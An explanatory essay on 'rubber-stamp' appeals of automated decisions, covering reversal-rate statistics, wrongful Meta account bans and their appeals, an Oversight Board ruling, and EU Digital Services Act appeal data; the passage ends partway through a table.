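# Rubber-Stamp Reconsideration: When Appeals of Automated Decisions Repeat the First Answer

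## How an automated decision gets a second look, and how to measure it

Banks, insurers, benefit offices and online platforms use software to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a treatment, a payment or an account. People who are refused can often ask for a second look. Rubber-stamp reconsideration is a second look that repeats the first answer with no real chance of changing it. The same software may run again, or an employee may approve an answer the software has already filled in.

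Second looks matter a good deal in law and policy. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people accept decisions partly because they can question them and get an impartial reconsideration, and warns that the public learns the process is for show when appeals lack real access to the record or any path to a remedy. The problem is older than AI, and some of the best records of second looks come from systems with little or no AI. The mathematics of reversal rates goes back to French court statistics from the 1830s.

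### From refusal to outside review

Suppose a patient has back pain, and her doctor asks her employer's health plan to pay for spinal injections. The plan's software checks the request against the coverage rules, finds no record that she has tried physiotherapy, and refuses. She has tried it, but the clinic's notes never reached the plan. This refusal is the initial decision, meaning the first ruling on a request, whether it comes from software, a person or both.

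She then asks the plan for a reconsideration, or internal review, which is a second look by the organisation that made the initial decision. The US federal rule for employer health plans, available in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives her at least 180 days to appeal. She may send new documents and get free access to the records relevant to her claim. If the treatment has not happened yet and the plan has a single appeal stage, the plan must answer within 30 days, or within 72 hours in an urgent case.

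If the plan refuses again, she may be able to seek external review, in which a body outside the organisation, such as a tribunal or a certified dispute company, looks at the case. Arrangements vary, but *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which presents a collection of US insurance rules and guidance for training and testing software, takes the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces as the typical case. There, third-party companies assess the merits of a denial, and their rulings are binding. The paper uses those rulings as a proxy for unbiased judgement, but acknowledges that a model that learns from past rulings also learns the bias in them.

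The patient may also want different things from each stage. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, list a review, a correction, a reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure among the things a person may demand. They also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. A letter from the physiotherapy clinic would probably get her a review, but whether it gets her the injections depends on who reads it and what that reader is allowed to do. An organisation can therefore open reviews readily and still change almost no decisions.

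### Two kinds of rubber stamp

The easiest second look is to rerun the same model on the same data. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, break an automated decision into the recorded facts about the person, a model that uses those facts to estimate a probability (that a borrower will repay, for example), and a threshold above which the software approves. A rerun changes none of these, so it gives the same answer even if the first one was wrong. Some systems have randomness built in and may answer differently the second time, but only by chance and without anyone having found the mistake.

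Freiesleben and colleagues identify three sorts of evidence that should lead a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. One is an error in the recorded facts, like the missing physiotherapy. Another is a relevant fact for which the system has no field, such as a surgeon's letter explaining that more physiotherapy would be dangerous for this patient. Both have to come from outside the system, and a rerun takes in no new information.

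Their remaining ground is disagreement between equally good models. Developers could usually have trained many other models on the same data that are just as accurate overall and differ only in details such as the random numbers used to start training. Suppose there are 100 of these models, and on this patient's file 70 refuse and 30 approve. Whichever answer the facts on file support, at least 30 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, assuming the file is accurate. The plan has only one of the 100, and running it twice doesn't show that the others disagree.

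Review by a person can also become a rubber stamp. The reviewer opens a file that already contains an answer in the form of a recommendation, score, code or draft refusal letter. In principle, the reviewer can do everything a rerun cannot, including calling the clinic. The danger is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

UK law on solely automated decisions gives people the right to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome, according to *What are the ADM safeguards?* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, a consultation draft from March 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The word "meaningful" matters because many decisions that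 count as automated have a human somewhere in the process, as Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* points out. If the human who intervenes merely signs the draft refusal, the patient has used all her rights and still has the same refusal.

Having a human decide on the basis of a model's recommendation can even make the decision harder to challenge. Huang and Grote note that the person contesting it must then find out both what the model recommended and how the human used the recommendation. The human may have read a sound recommendation carelessly or made up for a bad one. Huang and Grote leave this case aside as too complicated for their paper, though it is common.

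### Five questions about any second look

Most real reviews fall somewhere between a rubber stamp and a fully fresh judgement. The important quality is independence, the degree to which the second look can reach a different answer when the first was wrong. Five questions help to judge a review's independence.

1. Is the reviewer a different person or body?
2. Does the reviewer see the first answer before judging?
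3. Can new evidence enter?
4. Does the reviewer's method make different errors from the original method?
5. Does the reviewer have the time, the authority and a reason to reverse?

The US health plan rule explicitly addresses several of these. The reviewer may not be the person who refused the claim or that person's subordinate. If the refusal rests on a medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a health professional who had no part in the original decision. The review must also take account of everything the patient submits, whether or not the plan had it the first time. The rule forbids the reviewer to defer to the refusal, which makes this a fresh (de novo) review, but it does not stop the reviewer from seeing it. Experiments, rather than regulation, would have to settle whether people can read an answer and then give it no weight.

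Changing the reviewer does less than it seems to if everything else stays the same. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, observe that the second review on a platform uses the same policy, training and tools as the first. If both reviews misread a rule in the same way, the appeal fails and nobody notices. The French mathematician Cournot had the same worry about judges. In *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843, in a 2019 translation), he separated causes of error that belong to one judge, such as poor health, inattention or prejudice, from causes that affect everyone who studies the case. Adding judges helps with the first kind but does little about the second, which produces what statisticians now call correlated errors. For example, two doctors who read the same incomplete file will both conclude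 that the patient never tried physiotherapy. Language models that review each other's work raise the same concern.

The patient can submit new evidence only if they know what to send. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five points at which a challenge can break down. The person may not know the reason for the decision, or may know it but be unable to check it. There may be no forum to complain to, or the forum may have no standards for deciding. Or the person may win and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record. Stewart's example of an unusable explanation is telling someone that her risk score was 0.73. She understands the decision, in a sense, but she cannot verify the number or test what would have changed it.

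Authority is the easiest part of the last question to write into law. *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*, a briefing from the law firm Lowenstein, quotes California's requirement that the person reviewing an appeal know how to interpret the system's output and "have the authority to change the decision based on their analysis." The state's wider test of human involvement, as summarised in the National Law Review, also requires the person to analyse any other relevant information, so a reviewer who reads only the score would fail it.

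Review time is harder to legislate for, and there is some sign that it matters. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) compares 27 appeals at an e-commerce company. The 19 that ended in a reversal involved an average of 4.9 investigative actions, against 2.0 for the other eight. The sample is tiny, and the stronger appeals may have given staff more to look into. Still, a reviewer with time for only two actions would have struggled to do the work that most of those reversals involved.

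An organisation may have little reason to reverse its decisions. Huang and Grote point out that it may be better off if nobody finds its errors, since finding them can reduce trust in it or expose it to liability. An employee with full authority to reverse a decision may also know which outcome the employer would prefer.

### What a reversal rate can show

Outsiders can seldom answer all five questions, so they tend to rely on a single number, usually the reversal rate, or overturn rate, which is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes in the appellant's favour. A low rate does not by itself show that reviewers are rubber-stamping decisions, nor does a high rate show that the appeal system works.

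Three quantities lie behind the rate. Let *q* be the share of appealed refusals that are wrong, *s* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one, and *f* the chance that the reviewer reverses a right one by mistake. Wrong refusals contribute *qs* to the rate and right ones contribute (1 − *q*)*f*, so

reversal rate = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*

Now take two insurers with 1,000 appeals each, and suppose that neither ever reverses a right refusal, so that *f* is zero.

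| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among 1,000 appeals | 100 (*q* = 10%) | 500 (*q* = 50%) |
| Share of wrong refusals that the reviewer corrects (*s*) | 100% | 20% |
| Refusals reversed | 100 | 100 |
| Refusals upheld | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong refusals among those upheld | 0 | 400 (44%) |

Both insurers can publish a reversal rate of 10%, even though insurer A decides every appeal correctly and insurer B misses four out of five wrong refusals, giving 400 people a second wrong answer.

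Mistaken reversals make the reversal rate even harder to interpret. An insurer whose refusals are all correct, but whose reviewers mistakenly reverse one in ten of them, also reports 10%. Rearranging the formula as *f* + *q*(*s* − *f*) shows that a useful reviewer contributes the gap between *s* and *f*. A reviewer who tosses a coin has no gap and reverses half of the decisions, whatever their quality, which would make the appeal system look very active.

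Cournot derived the same formula for appeal courts by assuming, for simplicity, that a court is as likely to be right about a good judgement as about a bad one (*s* = 1 − *f* in the notation above). He had data from the French royal courts, which ruled on 85,161 civil and commercial appeals between 1830 and 1840 and reversed 27,141 of them (32%) in whole or in part. But he saw that this one rate could not determine both unknowns, the accuracy of the lower courts and the accuracy of the royal courts.

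Cournot had to make an assumption to get further. Following his contemporary Poisson, he first supposed that all judges were equally good and that royal courts did better only because they sat seven judges instead of three. On that assumption, the lower courts were right in about 77% of appealed cases and the royal courts in about 86%, and more than a third of the royal courts' reversals replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. Cournot thought this unfair to the senior judges, who had more experience. Using figures from France's highest court as well, he estimated that the lower courts were right about two-thirds of the time and the royal courts nearly always. Almost every reversal would then be a correction, yet the reversal rate is consistent with both estimates.

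Neither agreement nor disagreement between the two stages proves whether the first decision was right. Poisson, in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements* (1837, in a 2019 translation), split the probability that an appeal court confirms a judgement into the chance that both courts were right and the chance that both were mistaken. In Insurer B's 400 cases, both stages were mistaken.

A later independent check can tell the two insurers apart. An outside checker draws 90 of the 900 upheld cases at random and judges them without seeing the earlier answers. The checker should find no wrong refusals at insurer A and about 40 at insurer B. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a blind second judgement for appeals that a platform has granted, to estimate how many reversals were mistakes. The same method can be used on rejected appeals to estimate how many errors the reviewer missed. The checker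 also has to pass the five questions, because one who shares the insurer's misreading of the rules will find nothing wrong at B either.

Random selection can also show whether a second look has any effect. Agarwal and colleagues describe a study by Ames and others (2019) of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly picked 5 to 10% of its draft opinions for an in-house quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court later sent cases back.

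### Who appeals

All of this applies only to refusals that someone challenged. The appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, is usually well below 100%, and those who appeal are not a random sample of those who could.

Cournot expected people who appeal to have better cases than the rest. He reasoned that litigants who think their case is weak often accept the loss, so lower courts were probably right more often across all their cases than in the appealed ones. Agarwal and colleagues similarly assume that platform users are more likely to appeal a removal that is obviously wrong. But some people with good cases also don't appeal, because they are ill, short of time or unaware that they can, and Agarwal and colleagues note that groups which appeal less get less protection. So *q* among the appealed cases may be much higher or lower than the error rate among all refusals,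 and the reversal rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Reversals give a minimum count of wrong decisions. If the reviewer applied the original standard to the original evidence, each genuine reversal is one wrong decision, and there may be any number of others that nobody appealed. Agarwal and colleagues describe a platform that promised an error rate of no more than 3%, removed a million posts, and reversed 47,000 of the removals. That is 4.7% of removals, so the platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes or happened for some other reason. The minimum holds however few people appealed. But a platform can lower the count by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals, so Agarwal and colleagues refuse to treat a falling number of reversals as an improvement.

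Selection happens again at the next stage. Suppose that 90 of the 900 people whose refusals an insurer upheld go on to external review, and that the outside body reverses 60 of those refusals. Even if the outside body is always right, we know only that 60 refusals were wrong and 30 were right. The other 810 were never externally reviewed, so the share of wrong refusals among the 900 could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. The two-thirds reversal rate may not apply to the whole group, because people who persist through two rejections may well have the strongest cases or the best lawyers.

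New evidence also complicates the comparison. Our patient may win at external review because she has since obtained the clinic's notes. The refusal was wrong about her all along, but an internal reviewer who never had the notes may have judged the file correctly. Cournot made the same point about civil suits, which change as they move between courts, so an appellant can win without the higher court having really reversed the lower one. The distinction hardly matters to the patient, but anyone who uses external reversals to grade the internal reviewer could blame the reviewer for the failure of a process that never asked for the notes.

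Selection can produce large differences in success rates. Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those with an outcome, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart says the gap is almost certainly due to selection and does not infer that access to evidence causes success. All the disputes had reached a court, a regulator or some other formal channel, and 17 of the 28 without access to evidence were still unresolved. To learn about the refusals that nobody challenged, someone has to draw a random sample of them and judge them afresh.

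## Meta's account suspensions, where AI also handles appeals

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disables billions of accounts every year. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell accepts that many of these bans are legitimate but calls many others inexplicable, and adds that users often cannot appeal. McConnell is a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Meta's headline error rate counts posts, not accounts, so most of what outsiders know about account appeals comes from individual cases, company statements and one Board ruling.

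### From the notice to the closed case

Camille Hanson and her husband Calvin run a business from Portugal teaching English to non-native speakers, and their Facebook and Instagram accounts had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified Camille that it had marked the accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. It never told her which post was at fault, according to the Notebookcheck article *Instagram*, which draws on a New York Times investigation from July. She appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal a week later. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the reply: "You cannot request another review of this decision."

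On 24 September 2026 Meta shut down Toronto resident Jasmine Ault's 20-year-old Facebook account, an Instagram account from 2011 and another for her dog. She told The Canadian Press, in *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human after* (2026), that she had since been able to reach only chatbots. She also spoke to CBC News, and SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays its report. Within minutes of pressing the appeal button, she learned that Meta had closed her case and that she could not appeal again. The only explanation was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises extra support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket, saying she had used up her support interactions.

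One user complained in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that people can only press the appeal button, with nowhere to explain why the ban is wrong. If Hanson and Ault saw the same screen, neither could have given Meta any new information.

That matters most when someone has broken into the account. Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. In 2025 Meta banned six of her accounts, alleging child exploitation material. She lives in Atlanta, and shortly before the bans Meta had warned her about suspicious log-ins from Seattle and Singapore. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, she sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and a state consumer office, and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success. After the newspaper asked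 about her, Meta concluded that hackers had taken over the account and broken its child-safety rules. It gave the JuneteenthNY account back but maintained that the ban had been correct.

Meta may well have been right about what the account was doing, but it punished the wrong person. A reviewer who opened Meta's own security records could have found the strange log-ins that helped to clear her, while software that rechecked the same posts would have produced the same decision. Ault suspects a hack too, because she found suspicious log-in attempts and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. Meta has not publicly said why it banned her.

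For some users, press attention has worked better than Meta's appeal process. Meta restored the Hansons' accounts and apologised for its mistake after the New York Times raised their case. In New Zealand in 2025, the RNZ reporter Ke-Xin Li and her colleagues referred 18 accounts to Meta after the owners contacted the broadcaster. Meta reinstated 15 of them, including some whose bans it had already upheld on appeal. The 18 were not a random sample, and Meta may have reinstated some accounts only to avoid bad publicity. But where Meta had upheld a ban on appeal and then lifted it after a journalist intervened, either the appeal had missed a mistake or publicity had secured a result that the appeal could not.

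Some ordinary appeals succeed. ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* includes a page owner named Martinez who appealed successfully, lost her page again, and won a second time. Roberto Suarez, an Instagram influencer with more than 500,000 followers, also got his account back, but Meta suspended it again a few weeks later for alleged copyright violations. It lifted that suspension after the New York Times asked about it. Other appeals go unanswered. In CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts*, a Calgary DJ said Meta had promised a decision in one to two days, but he had been waiting for about 130 days.

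### Whether a person sees the appeal

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would move much of its enforcement to more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta said it would deploy each system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods, and that people would still review some content. Months later it laid off thousands of employees, including, as Constantin reports, people who did this kind of work.

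Constantin also writes that Meta said in March it would give AI more power to handle appeals. But Meta's announcement gives appeals of account disablement as an example of the critical decisions in which people will "continue to play a key role". *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a Meta policy page from the same day, is firmer and describes expert teams as "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement".

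AI does have some part in appeals, though. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) says that the appeals process now has fewer steps and "AI assistance for eligible cases", so that users get a decision sooner. It does not explain what the assistance is or which cases are eligible. The AI might only sort the queue, or it might also recommend a verdict for an employee to approve. A recommended verdict would comply with the wording of the policy page, but the employee's approval would still be a rubber stamp.

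The chatbot that talks to a user about an appeal may not be what decides it. Meta's *Customer support* page describes an AI assistant that explains content decisions, sets out the options for appeal and tracks an appeal's progress. Ault's complaint that she could reach only chatbots therefore shows that she could not discuss her case with a person, but not that a chatbot decided it. Meta also has reason to limit what such an assistant may do, because a bot that readily gives accounts back to people who have lost them could also give them to thieves. In May 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, hackers exploited a flaw in Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

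The speed of Ault's refusal is better evidence of automation, though not proof. An employee might have glanced at her file and agreed with the ban. Software might have closed the case before it counted as an appeal under Meta's policy. Or Meta may not always follow the policy. The Hansons' week-long wait doesn't prove a person was involved, since an automated refusal can sit in a queue. Meta could settle the matter by publishing how many account appeals it receives, how many a person decides, how long that person spends on each, and whether they see the AI's conclusion first.

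### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the New York Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Meta investigated and found that it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', that hackers had taken over two others, and that the fifth ban was justified.

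Meta also says that before deployment, it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI found twice as much violating content as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered around 80 languages. They can also detect combinations of events that look harmless individually, such as a log-in from a new place followed by a new password and edits to the profile. Such a system might have protected Rodney from the hackers.

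These are good reasons to let AI make more of the initial decisions. They could also support using it for appeals, since a tired contractor with a long queue may not judge better than a reliable model. But the figures cover only first decisions, and an appeal reviewer has to be good at the unusual cases that the first decision got wrong.

Suppose that human staff wrongly ban 1,000 accounts in a month, that the new AI would wrongly ban 870 (13% fewer) given the same work, and that everyone appeals. If Meta reruns the same AI on the same information, all 870 wrong bans stand. If human staff make the first decision and a separate reviewer corrects just 20% of the wrong bans, 800 stand, which is fewer even though the first stage is less accurate. If the AI decides first and the same reviewer corrects 20% of its wrong bans, 696 stand, the fewest of the three. So Meta's figures, if they hold for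 account bans, support using AI for the first decision, but they are not evidence about who should decide appeals.

To show how well its appeals work, Meta would have to publish the results of a blind, independent check of a random sample of its appeal decisions. It would also have to say whether the 13% covers accounts or posts, and whether "mistakes" include missed violations as well as wrongful bans. A tool could make fewer mistakes overall by missing fewer violations while still banning just as many innocent people.

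Roberts's point about the older tools has the same gap, because the age of the software that banned the Hansons does not explain why Meta refused their appeal a week later. The point is a fair defence of the new tools against the charge that they made the ban. If the new tools are as good as Meta says, running them on bans made by the old ones would be a sensible way to review those bans, because a different model may make different mistakes. Roberts did not say whether Meta had done this for the Hansons.

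Meta's broader error rate is even less relevant to the question. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That percentage is based on everything people posted, most of which nobody would think of removing. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, gave a more revealing estimate based only on removals. According to SmarterArticles, he wrote that Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day and that one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes.

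The two figures can both be true. If people posted 200 billion times in a quarter and Meta removed 5 million posts a day, it would remove about 450 million in all. If a fifth of those removals were wrong, the 90 million mistakes would be only 0.045% of everything posted. Meta says it has since cut its mistakes substantially, by about half in the United States in early 2025, so a fifth is probably too high now. In the same integrity report, Meta discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

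Meta publishes some data on appeals against content removals. In this data, Li found that the proportion of content restored after enforcement under the child exploitation rules rose from 1.41% to 13.66% in a year, while the proportion appealed rose from 4.38% to 9.91%. Meta warns that it decides some appeals in a later quarter than the removal, so dividing the proportion restored by the proportion appealed does not give a reversal rate. The rise in restorations could reflect better reviewers or more mistaken removals.

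### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, a ruling of 4 June 2026, is the closest thing to an outside check on Meta's account bans worldwide. It concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta permanently disabled in 2025. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third directed a sexual slur at her. Two other posts, one with an anti-gay slur and one with a photograph of a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, had nothing to do with her.

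Meta acted on the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there, and they escalated her complaint twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed the post with the slur but left the threats up. After the second, it found the threats and banned the account. The Board pointed out that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. It agreed with the ban and with the removal of all five posts.

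The Oversight Board was much more critical of the system behind the ban. Meta permanently bans accounts either for a single egregious violation, which the Board calls "one and done", or for strikes that build up over a year. The Board found the public rules hard to follow and in places contradictory. One page says that a user may be barred from posting for 30 days after five strikes, and another says after ten. On Instagram, Meta stops accounts that break its content rules from broadcasting live. It does not temporarily suspend them, so the next penalty is a permanent ban. This account had received ten such restrictions on live broadcasting. The Board suggested that a temporary block on posting would be more likely to change behaviour, and that a long but limited suspension might sometimes be fairer than a permanent ban.

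More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms. Many came from people who said that Meta had given no reason for their ban or had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Some said Meta refused their appeals within moments. The Board treated these reports as anecdotal, but they clearly influenced its principles for fair appeals. It said users should be able to give written reasons, and platforms should prioritise human review in edge cases, above all for "one and done" bans, where someone loses the whole account because of one error. The Board also wrote that appeals are "not effective if they run the same decision through the same automated process".

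That describes a rubber stamp very well, but the Board was stating a principle and did not test any of Meta's appeals to see whether they work this way. Meta chose the case and referred it, and the account holder submitted nothing, so we can't tell from the ruling how his ban would have fared on appeal. The Board's list of statistics that platforms should publish includes the number of disabled accounts, the rules they broke and the role of government requests. It omits the number of appeals, the reversal rate and the share of appeals that people decide, so outsiders could not tell from the listed statistics whether a platform's appeals ever correct anything.

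Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, but it expects to make some in future account cases. McConnell credited Meta with doing more than most social media companies, citing its AI support assistant, which can explain why content was removed and what the appeal options are. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reported in July that Meta had said it would respond in two months. Meta does not appear to have published a response by early December 2026.

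When The Canadian Press asked Meta about Ault in September, the company did not answer directly and pointed to a post about its support tools, including the AI assistant. Users in the European Union can take a failed appeal to a certified outside body, but Ault lives in Canada. The Oversight Board has no authority to hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts.

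## Platform appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

Camille and Calvin Hanson, who run their business from Portugal, had rights that Jasmine Ault in Toronto lacked. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 entitles users in the EU to have a platform's decision reviewed by the platform itself and by an outside body. Platforms must also publish figures on both kinds of review, so these appeals are much better documented than account bans elsewhere.

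### Complaints to the platform and disputes outside it

Article 20 of the Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to provide a free electronic complaint system. Users have at least six months to complain about a decision to remove or hide a post, suspend an account or stop it from earning money. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds, and it must explain its answer and tell the user about the outside bodies. Meta told the Hansons that they could not request another review, but that was true only of Meta's own process.

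Article 21 lets users take a dispute with a platform to an outside body. A national regulator certifies each body for up to five years, after checking that it is independent of platforms and users, has the right expertise and does not pay its members according to who wins. The user chooses the body and pays little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement, so a platform that loses can keep its original decision. The user can still go to court.

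Article 21 lets users take any decision covered by Article 20 to an outside body without first complaining to the platform. The body can hear disputes "including complaints that have not been resolved" internally, so unresolved complaints are only one kind of dispute it can hear.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). If every platform had rerun the same software on the same data, they would have reversed almost none, so internal review under the Act is not always a rubber stamp. The Commission's figure doesn't show how many of the about 115 million decisions that stood were wrong.

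The average also hides large differences. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis by Maynard, combined the largest platforms' standardised reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39%.

| Service | Internal complaints, July to December 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
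| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | not disclosed |

Most large social platforms reverse between 30% and 46% of the decisions users appeal. Marketplaces reverse far more, which suggests they remove products first and look carefully only when the seller objects. Some sellers may also have corrected the listing in the meantime. Either way, a SHEIN seller who doesn't appeal is probably giving up a good chance of winning.

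YouTube's rate may be low partly because many of the complaints it receives are hopeless. Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit obviously unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a limited time. YouTube reported 1.5 million suspensions of this kind, more than 90% of the total that Maynard found. But YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded, so repeatedly rejecting good complaints could also lead to suspensions.

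A platform can also close an appeal without upholding or reversing the original decision. In *Report Appeals*, which covers Tumblr, Automattic counts 161 appeals against its decisions on users' reports. It approved none, rejected two and classed the other 159 as invalid.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) separates complaints by type. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about removed posts and restored 786,034 posts, or 35%. It received 3.8 million complaints about terminated accounts and restored 861,537 accounts, or 23%. The percentages are approximate because some restorations followed complaints from an earlier period.

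People who complained that Facebook had left up something they had reported succeeded much less often. After 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary posts, Facebook removed 190,252 posts, or 10%. After 306,193 complaints about advertising and other business content, it removed 803 items, or 0.3%. Users may report many adverts because they dislike them, but repeating the first decision on every business complaint would still have produced almost the same result.

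Meta also publishes how many removals its software made, and these can be set against the complaints.

| Facebook's reason for removing posts | Removals made by software | Restorations per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94 |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 46 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
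| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

Apart from spam, complaints succeed far more often in the categories where software made most of the removals. This is what we would expect if people, or at least different software, were catching the first system's mistakes. The subject matter may explain some of the difference, since reviewers can agree more easily on whether a photograph shows a nipple than on whether a joke is hateful. Separate success rates for automated and human removals within each category would help settle the question, but Meta does not report them.

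### The human in Article 20(6)

Article 20(6) requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". It does not specify what the staff must do. On a strict reading, a person must contribute to every decision. A looser reading would let staff write the instructions, check samples and take over the hard cases while software decides the rest.

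Even the strict reading allows an employee to approve a pre-filled answer. Article 20 does not require platforms to assign a new reviewer, hide the first answer from the reviewer or spend a minimum time on each case. The US rule for employer health plans is stricter because it requires a different reviewer and forbids deference to the refusal. Courts have faced a similar question about human involvement under data protection law.

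Meta says that it employs staff to comply with Article 20 and that its reviewers get extensive training, but in describing how it handles complaints, it does not say that a person decides each one. It does say that all reports of illegal content go through manual review. Facebook's median time to act on those reports was 9.2 hours, compared with a median of 0.9 hours for complaints across Facebook and Instagram. The difference may reflect more automation in handling complaints, although allegations of defamation also take longer to judge than nude photographs.

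Meta could feasibly have a person look at every complaint. Facebook received roughly 10 million complaints in the half-year, including some about Instagram advertising, which is about 56,000 a day. At one minute each, a day's complaints would take about 116 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, enough to read an explanation and look into the account's history, they would take about 1,160 shifts. Meta says that around 40,000 people work on safety and security.

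Independent appeals would also help Meta, which uses appeals to monitor its software. If users win an unusual share of appeals against a tool, engineers may investigate it. Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions it later reverses, which is 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta calls the measure approximate because some restored posts did break the rules and some mistakes are never found. If similar software decided the appeals, it would repeat some of the first tool's mistakes, which would lower the overturn rate and make the tool look more accurate than it was.

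### Appeals Centre Europe and the missing content

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, has the best data on appeals made outside the platforms. The Centre is a certified body that takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes that year and found about 12,400 of them eligible.

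For each eligible dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the content. In a suspension case, this is the last post that led to the ban. The Centre's experts then judge whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions for human rights. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default, without reviewing the merits. In cases about content left up, it can instead follow the user's link and look at the post.

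The Centre overturned 1,714 decisions after review, upheld 1,193 and made 7,378 default decisions. Its overturn rate can therefore be either of two very different numbers:

- without defaults, 1,714 ÷ (1,714 + 1,193) = 59%
- with defaults, (1,714 + 7,378) ÷ (1,714 + 1,193 + 7,378) = 88%

The Centre is right to use 59% as its headline figure. A default makes sense as a penalty, because otherwise a platform could win by withholding the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the platform's decision was right.

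Maynard reports that 85.5% of the 7,770 outside disputes decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. This figure very probably includes defaults, though he does not say. If outside bodies overturned 59% of the cases they reviewed and about 65% of all their decisions were defaults, the combined rate would be 85.5%. The European Commission reports a much lower rate, 52%, for closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

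Defaults also distort comparisons between types of dispute. The last two columns below are estimates from the Centre's rounded totals.

| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Overturned after review | Default decisions | Overturn rate with defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
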